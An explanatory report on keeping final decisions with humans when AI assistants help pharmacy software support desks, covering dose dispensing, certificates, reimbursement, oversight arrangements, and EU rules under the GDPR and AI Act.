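# Human authority over final decisions when AI assists with medicine dispensing, certificates and reimbursement

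## Pharmacy support desks and the three functions at stake

Pharmacies depend on software for almost every step of dispensing a medicine, including fetching the prescription, labelling the package, keeping stock, working out what the patient owes and reporting the sale. Staff contact a support desk when a program fails or they do not understand what it shows. Assistants (conversational AI systems built on large language models) can now draft some of the desk's answers or give them directly.

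Many support questions concern a printer, a password or a menu, but others affect which medicines a patient receives, who can log in to a prescription system, or who pays. Human authority over final decisions is the principle that a person with the power and duty to decide settles these cases, regardless of the software's suggestion.

### Who is involved

A question usually starts with a pharmacist or a colleague at the counter or in the back office. The question goes to a supporter, a human support agent who helps pharmacies with their software. Supporters know the programs well, but they are usually not pharmacists at the pharmacy that is asking, and they need not be clinicians.

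The answer also affects others who take no part in the conversation. A prescriber, usually a doctor, chose the medicine and the dose. A payer covers part of the price; in Finland this is mainly Kela, the national social insurance institution. The patient, who has probably never heard of the support desk, takes the medicine and pays the rest.

National health systems add another layer of support. Finnish pharmacies fetch prescriptions from a central store run by Kanta, the country's digital health services, which has its own support desk. Kanta's *Customer service for professionals and system developers* lists telephone support on weekdays from 7 am to 5 pm, though users can report technical faults at any hour. A pharmacy with a login problem may therefore have two desks to choose from and has to guess which one's system is at fault.

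Denmark's central system is the Shared Medication Record (Fælles Medicinkort, or FMK). The Danish Health Data Authority (Sundhedsdatastyrelsen) publishes the guidance on it for pharmacies. The authority will become part of a new organisation, Digital Sundhed Danmark, on 1 January 2027, according to MedCom (2025), which is also involved in the merger.

### One question, from the pharmacy to the patient

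The following case is invented, but the rules in it come from Sundhedsdatastyrelsen's *Vejledning Apoteksfunktioner i FMK-online* (2026), a guide to what pharmacy staff can do in the web version of the Danish record.

A man gets his daily tablets in small pouches that a machine has packed in advance. When he goes into hospital, a doctor there puts the packing on hold. After he comes home, his own doctor would usually restart it, but pharmacy staff can too, and in this case a pharmacy employee does. A warning appears that the changes can only take effect when the next roll of pouches begins. The employee asks the software support desk whether the packing is running again.

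The literal answer is yes, because packing is active and the new pouches will come with the next roll. A supporter could correctly say so in ten seconds.

The guide tells staff to consider whether the man needs an extra "acute" pack to cover the gap until then, and says the doctor must contact the pharmacy about one. The useful next step is therefore to call the doctor. If the employee hears only "yes, it's running", perhaps nobody will make that call. The man may then go several days without packed medicines, or use old pouches from before the hospital changed his treatment.

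Nobody at the support desk in this story handled a medicine or a prescription. The supporter explained a message, the employee decided whether to act on it, and a doctor had to make the decision on an acute pack. The supporter's answer still influenced what the patient took. An AI assistant's answer would influence the patient in the same way, and it could also be correct but incomplete.

### Dose dispensing, certificates and reimbursement

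**Dose dispensing** means packing a patient's regular medicines, usually by machine, into one pouch for each time of intake. For example, instead of seven boxes, an 80-year-old Finnish woman with seven regular medicines receives a roll of pouches, one for Monday morning, one for Monday evening and so on. Kela's *How much reimbursement can you get for medicine costs?* explains that a delivery usually lasts two weeks, so that few tablets are wasted if her treatment changes, and that the service starts only after a doctor has agreed to it with her. Fimea, the Finnish medicines agency, names antibiotics and chemotherapy agents as examples of medicines that may not suit automated packing. Because she no longer sees each medicine in its own labelled box, a mistake in the underlying data can repeat in pouch after pouch before anyone notices.

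A **certificate** here is a digital credential that proves to a health system who a user or organisation is, not a doctor's note. In Finland, a pharmacist carries one on a smart card from the Digital and Population Data Services Agency. According to Kanta's *Certificates and smart cards*, the card is used to identify the person and to sign documents and electronic prescriptions.

If the chip in a pharmacist's card breaks, she can no longer use the card to log in or to sign the record of each medicine she hands out, a signature that Kanta treats as part of dispensing. A replacement card can get her back into the information systems, but the permanent one takes longer. Suomi.fi's *ID cards for regulated social welfare and healthcare professionals* gives a delivery time of about two weeks, with the activation code sent in a separate letter. She will ask the support desk how to keep working that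 day.

Software needs certificates, as people do. The Danish record accepts calls from a pharmacy's own system only if the pharmacy has put that system's certificate on an approved list, and Sundhedsdatastyrelsen mentions batch runs for dose dispensing as one use of such calls. An access problem can therefore delay a patient's dose pouches. Support staff may also have their own credentials. Finland has a separate "operator card" for outsiders such as a software supplier's representatives.

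**Reimbursement** is the part of a medicine's price that a public scheme or an insurer pays. Finland has three rates: 40%, 65% and 100% of the sales price or of a fixed reference price. Adults first pay an initial deductible, EUR 70.33 in 2026, out of their own pockets. Kela works through the example of a customer who has bought nothing else that year:

| Medicine | Price (EUR) | Rate | Counts towards the deductible (EUR) |
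|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25.00 | 40% | 25.00 |
| Second | 20.00 | 65% | 20.00 |
| Third | 105.00 | 100% | 25.33 |
| Total | 150.00 | | 70.33 |

The remaining EUR 79.67 of the third medicine falls under the 100% rate, so the customer pays only a copayment of EUR 4.50 on that part. She pays EUR 74.83 in total. If she buys the same three medicines again later in the year, she pays EUR 26.50 under the same rules. Answering even a simple question such as "why did the price change?" therefore requires her running total.

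The pharmacy gets that total from Kela, with her consent, and Kela's *Reimbursement directly at the pharmacy* describes how the system deducts the reimbursement from the price at the counter. Denmark calculates reimbursement differently, so an explanation that is correct in Finland can be wrong there. The Danish period runs for twelve months from the first purchase of a reimbursable medicine rather than by calendar year, and the subsidy depends on the price of the cheapest equivalent product even when the customer buys a more expensive one.

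### How an assistant produces an answer

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict the likely next word, and it writes answers by doing this repeatedly. The training text may contain little or nothing about a particular company's pharmacy software, and any information it does contain becomes outdated.

Developers therefore usually add a search step. When a pharmacy sends a message, a program searches stored manuals, instructions and earlier support cases for passages that resemble the question. The model then writes its answer using those passages, the message and the company's standing instructions. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, is meant to reduce outdated or invented content by tying the answer to approved text.

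The result can only be as current as the store, and keeping the store current on reimbursement takes a lot of work. Kela's reimbursement instructions for pharmacies, *Apteekkien sairausvakuutusohjeet* (2026), ran to 130 pages in the June edition. Kela's list of bulletins (2026) then records a 16 October notice about the 2027 deductible and changes to the instructions from 1 November. An assistant that draws on last year's support cases may give last year's deductible in a well-written answer.

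Even a flawless store of documents doesn't show the current state of a live system. A manual can explain how to renew an expired certificate, but not whether a particular pharmacist's certificate has expired. That information is in a database, which the assistant can check only if developers have built a connection to it and given the assistant permission to use it. In this report, "hidden system state" means facts the assistant can't look up because it lacks such a connection or permission.

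Ståhlberg's (2025) master's thesis at Aalto University in Finland, *Enhancing Pharmacy IT Support with a Conversational AI Agent*, describes an assistant she built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio for the pharmacy software company Pharmadata. Its only source was a collection of anonymised old support cases, so it could not check whether a certificate had expired, whether a user had the right permissions or whether a device was offline. In tasks that depended on such facts, it sometimes produced instructions that sounded right but did not fit the situation.

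A stronger language model would only partly help with this. It might prompt the employee to read the expiry date off the screen, but its answer would then depend on what the employee reports. Ståhlberg recommends giving the assistant controlled access to live information where technically feasible. That would reduce the reliance on employee reports, but it would also require a decision about how much access to allow, since permission to issue a new certificate carries much more authority than permission to read an expiry date.

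### The Pharmadata desk

Pharmadata was founded in 1989, is wholly owned by the Finnish Pharmacists' Association and had 44 employees in 2024. Its two main systems, pd3 and Omapd, handle dispensing, billing, stock and prescriptions. Together they accounted for about two thirds of the support requests that Ståhlberg analysed.

The desk takes questions by telephone and email during office hours only. Support staff write up each case by hand as a "ticket". A pharmacy that is open on a Saturday has nobody at Pharmadata to ask, which is one attraction of an assistant. Kanta's service for citizens already has a chatbot that covers such gaps. Kanta (2025) told users that the chatbot would stay available around the clock over Christmas, while the telephone and email service was closed.

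The desk recorded 5,855 tickets between 1 August and 15 September 2025, or roughly 180 per working day. The percentages below are Ståhlberg's, and the counts are calculated from them.

| Category | Share of tickets | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous and other | 26% | 1,520 |
| Billing | 19% | 1,110 |
| Prescription handling | 11% | 640 |
| Device issues | 11% | 640 |
| Inventory management | 10% | 590 |
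| Access and certificates | 9% | 530 |
| Reporting | 6% | 350 |
| Dose dispensing | 5% | 290 |
| Network and connectivity | 3% | 180 |

These figures measure the desk's workload and are a poor guide to how many separate problems pharmacies had. Supporters close a ticket after each response and open a new one if the same issue needs more work, so one problem can appear several times. The roughly 290 dose dispensing tickets may represent far fewer incidents. If dose dispensing problems take more responses to resolve than a jammed printer does, their share of the tickets also overstates their share of the problems.

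The categories fit the three functions only loosely. Billing covers invoice corrections, missing transactions and validation errors, but the thesis does not report reimbursement separately. Prescription handling includes rejected electronic prescriptions and wrong medication codes, some of which could affect what a patient receives. Miscellaneous, the largest category, includes cases that involve several systems, and support staff sort tickets by hand, not always consistently. The priority labels add little, because the desk rated 96.7% of tickets "medium", a label for standard enquiries and non-urgent technical issues that could easily include a question like the one about the man's pouches. The three functions are clearly routine work at the desk, but these data do not show how many tickets involved a decision with consequences for a patient.

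Ståhlberg went on to test her assistant on 100 questions modelled on these tickets, and she favours bringing such assistants in gradually. In her discussion of ethics she singles out guidance that can influence medication workflows, access rights or reimbursement. A model can write with confidence even when its reasoning is hard to verify, she argues, and in these areas a mistake can do more than cause technical inconvenience. Human supporters should therefore "remain responsible for final decisions until the CAI model can be fully trusted" to act on such matters itself. (CAI, short for conversational AI, is her term for the assistant.)

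This is a judgement about responsibility. Her test scored the assistant's answers but did not observe supporters making decisions, so it cannot show that they would catch the errors. The recommendation also puts supporters in charge, although the acute pack in the Danish case was for a doctor to decide, and Kela decides whether a patient in Finland is entitled to reimbursement. It sets no threshold for "fully trusted" either, and no human supporter would meet the standard if it meant never being wrong.

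## What final decision authority means

Ståhlberg's recommendation is about final decisions, but elsewhere in the thesis Ståhlberg writes that responsibility for "final action" must stay with staff who can verify system states and assess risks. Deciding and acting are different tasks, and a pharmacy, a support desk and software can divide them in several ways.

### Suggesting, deciding, acting and answering for the result

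Suppose a new employee at a pharmacy can't open prescriptions in the dispensing program, and her manager writes to the support desk. An AI assistant drafts a reply saying the employee's account probably lacks a certain role, which a support worker can add. This suggestion changes nothing by itself. The manager decides whether the employee should have the role. A support worker or a script then carries out the decision by changing the setting. If the employee later reads records she had no reason to open, the manager has to answer for giving her access, and the software company may have to explain why the role covered more than its name suggested.

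Software can suggest, decide and act in place of a person. But a court or regulator can't hold a program accountable, so a person or organisation remains responsible for the result.

On an ordinary support call, one supporter may find the fault, choose the remedy and type it in, which makes these jobs easy to confuse. Automation can divide them between people and machines. When a machine packs pouches that a doctor has ordered, the doctor has made the decision and the machine carries it out. If a supporter copies a setting from the assistant's draft without knowing what it does, the supporter has acted but the assistant has in effect decided. The supporter's name in the change history shows who entered the setting, but not necessarily who chose it.

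### The conditions for real authority

Final decision authority is the power and duty to decide what happens in a case, with the information, competence and time to reject the AI's suggestion.

Information means access to the facts the answer depends on, from a source other than the draft. A supporter who can look up a certificate's expiry date can correct an assistant that has no access to it, but one who sees only the pharmacy's message and the draft has no more information than the assistant had.

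Competence is the ability to recognise a wrong answer to a particular kind of question. Someone with ten years of experience in billing support may be able to spot a wrong answer about a rejected invoice, but not about the dose of a blood thinner.

The time available to check a draft depends on how the desk organises its work. If a manager expects 40 approvals an hour, each draft gets 90 seconds. Even a diligent supporter can't check a draft in that time if opening and reading the relevant log takes three minutes.

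The power to refuse means the supporter can reject the draft, rewrite it, leave the question open or pass it to someone else, without asking permission or being penalised in her performance figures. She has very little to decide if her screen has an "approve" button and no practical alternative.

Fully meeting one condition doesn't make up for the lack of another. For example, an hour with the draft doesn't help a supporter who can't judge a dose. If the reviewer lacks the means or the time to find an error, the sign-off is nominal review. It leaves the same name and timestamp in the records as a real check. It can also itself cause harm, because a pharmacy that sees a supporter's name under an answer may reasonably assume she checked it.

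A decider can meet these conditions without redoing all the work. She must be able to find an error and have some basis for judging when to look for one. A doctor who reads a laboratory value doesn't rerun the test, but she still chooses the treatment, because she can order a second test, knows roughly when such values are misleading, and can set the number aside if it doesn't fit the patient. How carefully a decider should check depends on how serious an error would be, so a quick read is enough for a support worker to approve a draft on how to change the paper size.

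### From advice to full autonomy

The possible arrangements run from software that only offers information to software that acts with nobody reviewing single cases.

| Arrangement | What the software does | When a human can stop an error |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Offers information; a human writes the answer or makes the change | Before anything happens |
| Draft-and-approve | Prepares the complete answer or change | Before it takes effect, by withholding approval |
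| Automatic action with undo | Acts at once and reports what it did | Afterwards, while the effect is still reversible |
| Automatic action with sampled checks | Acts; a human later examines some of the cases | Afterwards, and only in the cases examined |
| Full autonomy | Acts without routine review | Only by changing or switching off the system |

Advice and draft-and-approve both keep the decision in each case with a human if the conditions above hold. Draft-and-approve is more fragile, because a supporter who writes the answer herself must at least form a view of the problem, but she can approve a finished draft without one.

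An undo option lets a human reverse a decision that the software has already made. This is nearly as good as deciding in advance if somebody notices the error and the decision is easy to reverse. But it can't supply a step that nobody took. When the man came back from hospital, restarting the pouches was correct, but nobody called his doctor.

Sampled checks serve a different purpose. A company can use them to measure how often its assistant makes errors and whether it is getting worse, but a small sample protects almost no individual patients. Suppose that an assistant handles *n* cases and makes errors in a share *e* of them, and that a human examines a random share *s* and recognises every error in it. The expected number of uncaught errors is *n* × *e* × (1 − *s*). At Pharmadata's volume of about 180 tickets per working day, an error rate of 2% would mean 3.6 errors a day, and a reviewer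 who checked 5% of tickets would find one roughly every five or six days.

An assistant's place in the table depends on which act is being classified. If it replies directly to a pharmacist, who then changes something in the dispensing program, it is only an adviser on that change. But it sends the reply itself, without human review. A company can therefore truthfully describe the same product as both "advice only" and fully automated support. Ståhlberg recommends that the assistant answer well-documented routine questions itself, but that it only draft or retrieve information, without giving the final guidance, in tasks that need system checks, clinical judgement or changes to access.

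### What users accepted in a home medication study

*Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) compared three of these arrangements in a prototype for people who take medicines at home. The system recognises a medicine, gives reminders and records each intake. In one version, the user had to confirm the recognised medicine before the system recorded the intake. In another, the system recorded the intake automatically and offered an undo button. The fully automatic version started the recognition itself and offered neither routine confirmation nor undo, though it still warned the user about a wrong medicine.

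Participants tried each version in three scenarios: taking the right medicine on time, responding to a reminder about a late dose, and picking up the wrong container. The containers were empty or held placebos. You and Zhou collected 53 questionnaires, but only 32 people completed all three versions, and the results for some scales are based on 27 of them. The ratings below run from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Confirmation | Undo | Fully automatic |
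|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and control | 3.86 | 4.01 | 3.14 |
| Trust and reliance | 3.86 | 4.00 | 3.72 |
| Safety and reassurance | 4.22 | 4.09 | 3.22 |
| Overall satisfaction | 4.06 | 4.31 | 3.22 |
| Interruption (higher is worse) | 3.06 | 3.31 | 2.62 |

Seventeen people ranked undo first, twelve chose confirmation and three chose full automation. The difference between undo and confirmation was not statistically significant on any of these measures, so the study is much stronger evidence that people prefer some control to none than that they prefer undo to confirmation. People liked full automation least, even though it interrupted them least.

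In interviews with 11 older adults, five preferred full automation, mostly because it spared them from having to remember things or press small buttons. A person with a hand tremor may find repeated confirmation an added burden. But three of these five still wanted control over some decisions. One wanted confirmation for prescription changes and data sharing, another wanted it when a medicine might be wrong, and a third wanted final authority over dosage changes and online payments.

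You and Zhou also propose choosing between arrangements according to how routine a task is and how severe the consequences of an error would be.

| | Low severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|
| Very routine | Automate with clear feedback | Automate with immediate undo or review |
| Not routine | Automate with review or explanation | Require explicit confirmation before action |

The table is a design proposal that You and Zhou drew up from earlier research and used to choose their scenarios. Their experiment did not test whether following it prevents errors. They kept the recognition process the same in all three versions and asked people how they felt about using them, so "safety and reassurance" in the results refers to how safe people felt. The study measured acceptance, and people may well accept an arrangement that lets errors through or dislike one that catches them.

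For a support desk, the "very routine, high severity" cell is the doubtful one. Restarting a patient's dose packing may be an everyday task for a pharmacy, but an error can affect what the patient takes. The restart can be undone easily until the machine has packed the roll, with some trouble until the pharmacy has delivered it, and not at all once the patient has swallowed the tablets. The paper by You and Zhou mentions reversibility in the text but not in the table, where it probably belongs for pharmacy work. The study's participants were also deciding about their own (pretend) medicines, while a supporter's approval affects someone who isn't part of the conversation and can't undo the decision.

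### Which human decides

The rule "a human decides" is incomplete because it doesn't specify which human, and the people involved in a pharmacy question are competent in different things. A supporter can open a log and has the authority to conclude that a prescription arrived with an empty dosage field, but her job doesn't qualify her to decide what the patient should take.

| Question | Who decides | What the others contribute |
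|---|---|---|
| Did the program receive and store the prescription correctly? | Supporter | The pharmacist describes what the screen shows |
| Can the pharmacy hand out this medicine now? | Pharmacist | The supporter reports what the log contains |
| Should the dose or the treatment change? | Prescriber | The pharmacist raises the doubt |
| Is the patient entitled to reimbursement? | Payer | The pharmacy supplies the purchase data |

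National rules differ on which decisions belong to the pharmacist and which to the prescriber, and some let pharmacists adjust a prescription within limits. The software supporter's position hardly varies between countries. The International Pharmaceutical Federation's *An artificial intelligence toolkit for pharmacy* (2025) aims to help pharmacists use AI without undermining their "critical thinking or professional judgment". It also recommends human oversight as a guard against fabricated output. An AI assistant that sends a dosing question to a software supporter involves a human but bypasses the professional judgement that the federation wants to protect.

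Escalation therefore has to name a role. "Support staff" can't judge a question about a dose any more than the program can. They can establish the technical facts and pass the question on, but only if they know that the decision isn't theirs.

### Two test cases

In the first of two invented cases, a pharmacist can't log in. The assistant drafts an answer saying her certificate has expired and she should order a new card. A support worker approves the draft without opening the log, which would have shown that the certificate was valid and the card reader had failed. The pharmacist orders a card she doesn't need and still can't log in.

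Whether the supporter held final decision authority depends on why she didn't look at the log. If she had access to it, knew how to read it and had the time, she had real authority and used it carelessly. If she had no access, or had only 90 seconds, her approval was nominal review and the fault lies with whoever designed the work. The records are identical in both cases, but the remedies differ, since reminding her to be careful might help only in the first. The cases are harder to separate if nearly every supporter stops looking after a few hundred correct drafts, which experiments on reviewers suggest is a real danger. A company that knows this and still relies on supporters' vigilance is choosing to design the work that way.

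In the second case, a warning appears when a pharmacist opens a prescription, and she asks the support desk whether she can ignore it. The supporter says it is a known display fault, so the pharmacist hands out the medicine. But the warning was genuine, and the program had dropped a line from the dosage instructions.

The pharmacist had the power and the duty to decide whether to hand out the medicine, and she was competent to judge the dose. But she depended entirely on the supporter for one missing piece of information, and the supporter's remark about software settled the matter in practice. It would have been better if the supporter, instead of giving a verdict, had told her that the log contained two dosage lines, that the screen displayed one, and that she had to judge what followed from this. She could then have refused to go ahead.

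Suppose the supporter's reply was a draft that she had approved without checking. The pharmacist trusts it because a person sent it, and the supporter approved it partly because a pharmacist would make the real decision, so neither has looked for the error.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The same problem has arisen in European law over credit scores. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention,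 express their view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for decisions based on health data, which generally require explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law.

In 2018, the EU's data protection authorities settled on guidelines under which a decision still counts as "solely" automated if a human is added at the end of the process only as a token gesture. They expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

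The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay. A lender had turned down an applicant after receiving such a score. The Court held that, although the lender had refused the loan, calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The judges reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, there would be a gap in legal protection, because the agency would say that it hadn't decided and the bank could not explain the score.

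Under the ruling, a suggestion can count as the decision even when someone else formally decides, much as in the second test case. The ruling has limited application to a support desk, however, because most support answers are about software and decide nothing about an identifiable person. The case also concerned a probability score about an individual, and the Court did not set how often a recipient must follow a suggestion before it counts as the decision. The ruling would matter more if staff approved nearly every output that determined whether a particular pharmacist kept her access or a particular patient received a benefit.

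### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets out what oversight should consist of, but only for systems that it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, part of an online edition of the Act, gives the current text. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or has it developed, must build it so that the people overseeing it can do five things:

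- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation that uses the system, the "deployer", must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also monitor how the system works, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and tell affected workers before using it at work.

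The two articles cover information, competence and the power to refuse, but neither mentions the overseer's time. "Necessary support" could be read to include time, but a deployer could also appoint a trained and authorised supporter and give her 90 seconds per draft. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that the Act concentrates on providers and so doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of over-reliance. A desk's workload is part of that context, and the company that built the assistant may have no say in it. The split between provider and deployer might matter less at Pharmadata, since a company that configures an assistant and runs it at its own desk is probably both.

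### Whether a pharmacy support assistant is high-risk

The GDPR doesn't sort AI systems into risk classes, although it requires an impact assessment for data processing that is likely to create a high risk. Ståhlberg's statement that the GDPR and the AI Act classify systems in this field as high-risk is therefore too broad. The AI Act does sort systems by risk, and the European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two routes into the high-risk class.

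One way an AI system can be high-risk is if it is a product covered by an EU law listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. Annex I includes the law on medical devices. A billing and stock program doesn't become a medical device just because a pharmacy uses it, but a program whose maker intends it to recommend doses might well be one. An assistant built into that program could then come under the Act.

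Amendments that took effect in July 2026 narrow this route for support tools, with an exception. Under the new wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), systems used solely for "non-safety related aspects of user assistance" are not safety components, but systems whose failure would endanger health and safety are. An assistant that explains dose dispensing screens is hard to classify because it assists users, but a wrong answer could harm a patient. Even if it counted as a safety component, this route would apply only if it also belonged to an Annex I product that needs outside assessment.

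The other route is Annex III, which lists uses in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and access to essential services. Support for pharmacy software isn't on the list. The nearest entry covers systems that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to evaluate people's eligibility for public benefits, including healthcare. Explaining a price change to a pharmacy is fairly different from that, but a tool that decided claims for Kela would be much closer. A listed system can still be exempt from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, and a provider that relies on it must document its reasoning and register the system.

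An assistant that answers questions about how to use pharmacy software is therefore probably not high-risk, but the same language model in another product could be. Under the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, classification starts from the system's purpose "as specified by the provider". This test is predictable for companies, but it depends more on how a product is described than on what people ask it. A notice that the assistant is "for technical questions only" may keep it out of the high-risk class, even though a hurried pharmacist may still ask it about a dose. More detailed guidance was in draft in 2026, and the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page invited comments until 23 July.

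### Which rules apply now

The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "digital omnibus" containing the July amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 therefore don't yet bind anyone.

Systems already in use before those dates stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. A company may replace an assistant's underlying language model every few months, so whether the assistant stays exempt will depend largely on what counts as a significant change.

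Some duties already apply, whether or not a system is classed as high-risk. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary, says the duty to tell users they are dealing with a chatbot has been in force since 2 August 2026. Under the omnibus, companies must still take measures to support their employees' understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that anyone reaches a sufficient level. A supporter who approves drafts today has no right under the AI Act to the competence, authority and support that Article 26 describes. Her employer decides whether she gets them and the time to use them.

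## The arguments for leaving the final decision with a human

The AI Act probably doesn't oblige a company to have a human approve its support assistant's answers before they reach a pharmacy, and Article 22 of the GDPR applies to only a few of those answers. A company that wants supporters to keep the final decision therefore needs reasons of its own. It can argue that supporters can check facts the assistant can't see, that the assistant's errors are hard to notice, or that somebody has to be accountable for harm. All three arguments have some merit, but none is enough to justify having a human approve every answer.

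### Hidden system state

Suppose a pharmacist writes that she can't open prescriptions. Her certificate may have expired, she may lack a permission, or the national system may be down, and her message could read the same in each case. A supporter who opens the right screen can find out which it is. The argument is:

1. In some support cases, the right answer depends on the current state of a live system.
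2. The assistant can't read that state.
3. A supporter can read it, and has the time to do so.
4. Whoever settles a case should know the facts on which the answer depends.
5. Therefore a supporter, rather than the assistant, should settle these cases.

Ståhlberg's test supports the first two premises for the assistant she built. She traced its errors in such tasks to missing information about the live system, and found nothing wrong with its vocabulary or sentence structure. She didn't test the premise about supporters, which won't always hold. A supporter at Pharmadata may be able to open the company's own logs but not Kanta's, and would then have to guess as well.

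The obvious objection is that the assistant lacks this information only because it is not connected to the relevant systems, and developers can connect it. Once it can read expiry dates, the argument no longer applies to expired certificates. If developers also connect it to the list of permissions and the status of each device, the argument no longer applies to tasks that depend on those either.

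A defender of the argument should concede most of this. If the assistant and the supporter read the same database field, the supporter's check adds nothing. But some facts aren't in any database. When the man in the earlier example comes home from hospital, the record can show that his dose packing is active, but not whether he still has old pouches in a kitchen drawer. The supporter can't see the drawer either, so here the argument favours the pharmacist, who can phone him.

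In other cases the database contains the relevant fact, but the fact doesn't settle the question. For example, an assistant that can read a new employee's permissions still can't decide for her manager whether she should have broader access.

Partial access can also mislead. An assistant that can read certificate records but not the status of card readers may correctly report that a certificate is valid and leave the pharmacist thinking nothing is wrong. A company would therefore have to retest each task after adding a connection, rather than assume that more data has made the answer safe. The argument that a human should decide because the assistant cannot see the state of the system holds for as long as the assistant cannot see it, and the company can look up which tasks that still applies to.

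### Errors that read well

The next argument is about how wrong answers look to the people who receive them, so it would apply even if the assistant had access to every relevant system.

1. The assistant sometimes gives wrong answers.
2. A wrong answer often reads as well as a right one, so pharmacy staff can't tell them apart by the wording.
3. Some wrong answers cause harm if the pharmacy acts on them.
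4. A human reviewer would catch a useful share of these errors.
5. Therefore a human should review answers before the pharmacy acts on them.

The premise about wording has reasonable support. Ståhlberg's assistant scored 4.20 out of 5 for clarity but 3.78 for accuracy. The Pharmacists' Defence Association (PDA), a British organisation that represents individual pharmacists, warns in *AI uses in healthcare* (2026) that generated text can look authoritative even when no evidence supports it. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Applications of AI in pharmacy practice*, a 2025 introduction for pharmacists, users who lack subject knowledge find such errors hard to spot. The article adds that a model may answer the same question differently at different times. A supporter who approved a correct answer about invoice corrections on Monday therefore can't assume that the answer to the same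 question will be correct on Tuesday.

This also weakens the case for relying on a reviewer. If a pharmacist can't find the error by reading the text, a supporter who reads only the same text is not much better placed to find it. If a draft explains a price change using last year's deductible, a supporter who approves it because it reads well makes the same mistake as a pharmacist who trusts it.

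Supporters can catch some errors just by reading the draft, because they know the software and will notice if it sends the pharmacy to a menu that doesn't exist. They miss the errors that fit what they expected to see. To catch those, a supporter has to compare the draft with something the assistant didn't write, such as Kela's current instructions, the log, or a diagnosis she wrote down before opening the draft. The PDA tells pharmacists to make sure their decisions are "independently justified", and the same standard is right for supporters.

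The argument therefore supports an independent check but not a sign-off, and it doesn't specify who or what should do the checking. A short program can compare every amount in a draft with the current table of deductibles, and it will be as thorough with the two-hundredth draft as with the first. A second language model that is given only the pharmacy's message and the draft is a weaker check, because it is missing the same facts as the first model and may well accept the same plausible mistake. A human is still the better choice when no written source contains the answer, or when somebody has to phone the pharmacy and ask what is on the screen.

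### Someone has to answer for harm

Even an assistant that made fewer errors than any supporter would sometimes be wrong, and a patient might come to harm. This is the starting point for the argument from accountability:

1. When a support answer contributes to harm, someone should answer for it.
2. Software can't answer for anything.
3. Only a person who decided the case can properly answer for the result.
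4. Therefore a person should decide each case.

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the traditional view that a machine's manufacturer or operator is responsible for what it does. Matthias thought this unfair for machines that learn, such as those built on neural networks, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict, even in principle, how they will behave. In his view, society could either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap" that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

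A supporter can't predict what a language model will write, but under draft-and-approve she sees the draft before anyone acts on it. This closes the responsibility gap only if she is able to check the draft. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises Matthias's principle that the less people can directly control a technology, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. By this principle, holding a supporter responsible when she has 90 seconds per draft is at least as unreasonable as holding the manufacturer responsible.

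**A company can be liable for a decision that no individual signed.** It is doubtful, at least in law, that only the person who made a decision can answer for the harm it causes. A pharmacy that loses money because of bad software support may have a contract claim against the software company, whoever wrote the answer. Employers generally have to pay for harm that their employees cause at work. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, covers software. Someone injured by a defective program can claim from its manufacturer without proving carelessness, but must still prove the defect and its link to the injury. In Utah, where a pilot lets an AI system renew some prescriptions, no clinician signs each renewal.

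Philosophers have also described human control in a way that doesn't require a human to approve each case. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) took the term "meaningful human control" from the debate on autonomous weapons and set two conditions for it. "Tracking" means the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. "Tracing" means people can always trace an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

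A product manager could satisfy the tracing condition by studying the test results and deciding that the assistant may answer questions about resetting passwords. Each of those answers could then be traced to her, even though nobody approved them one by one. The tracking condition is harder to satisfy. An assistant that can't check whether a certificate has expired doesn't respond to the relevant facts, and putting a supporter's name under its answer doesn't help unless she has checked the certificate herself.

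Defenders of individual responsibility can reply that answering for harm involves more than money. The patient may want an explanation, and other patients need someone to prevent a repeat. A company can do both if it keeps records, and Ståhlberg recommends logging everything the assistant does so that support staff can see how a response came about. But compensation comes after the harm, and a company might calculate that paying an occasional claim is cheaper than preventing the error. A support worker who is handling one patient's case and has the power to stop the answer can prevent that particular harm. This is a good reply, but it concerns prevention rather than accountability, and it depends on her finding the error.

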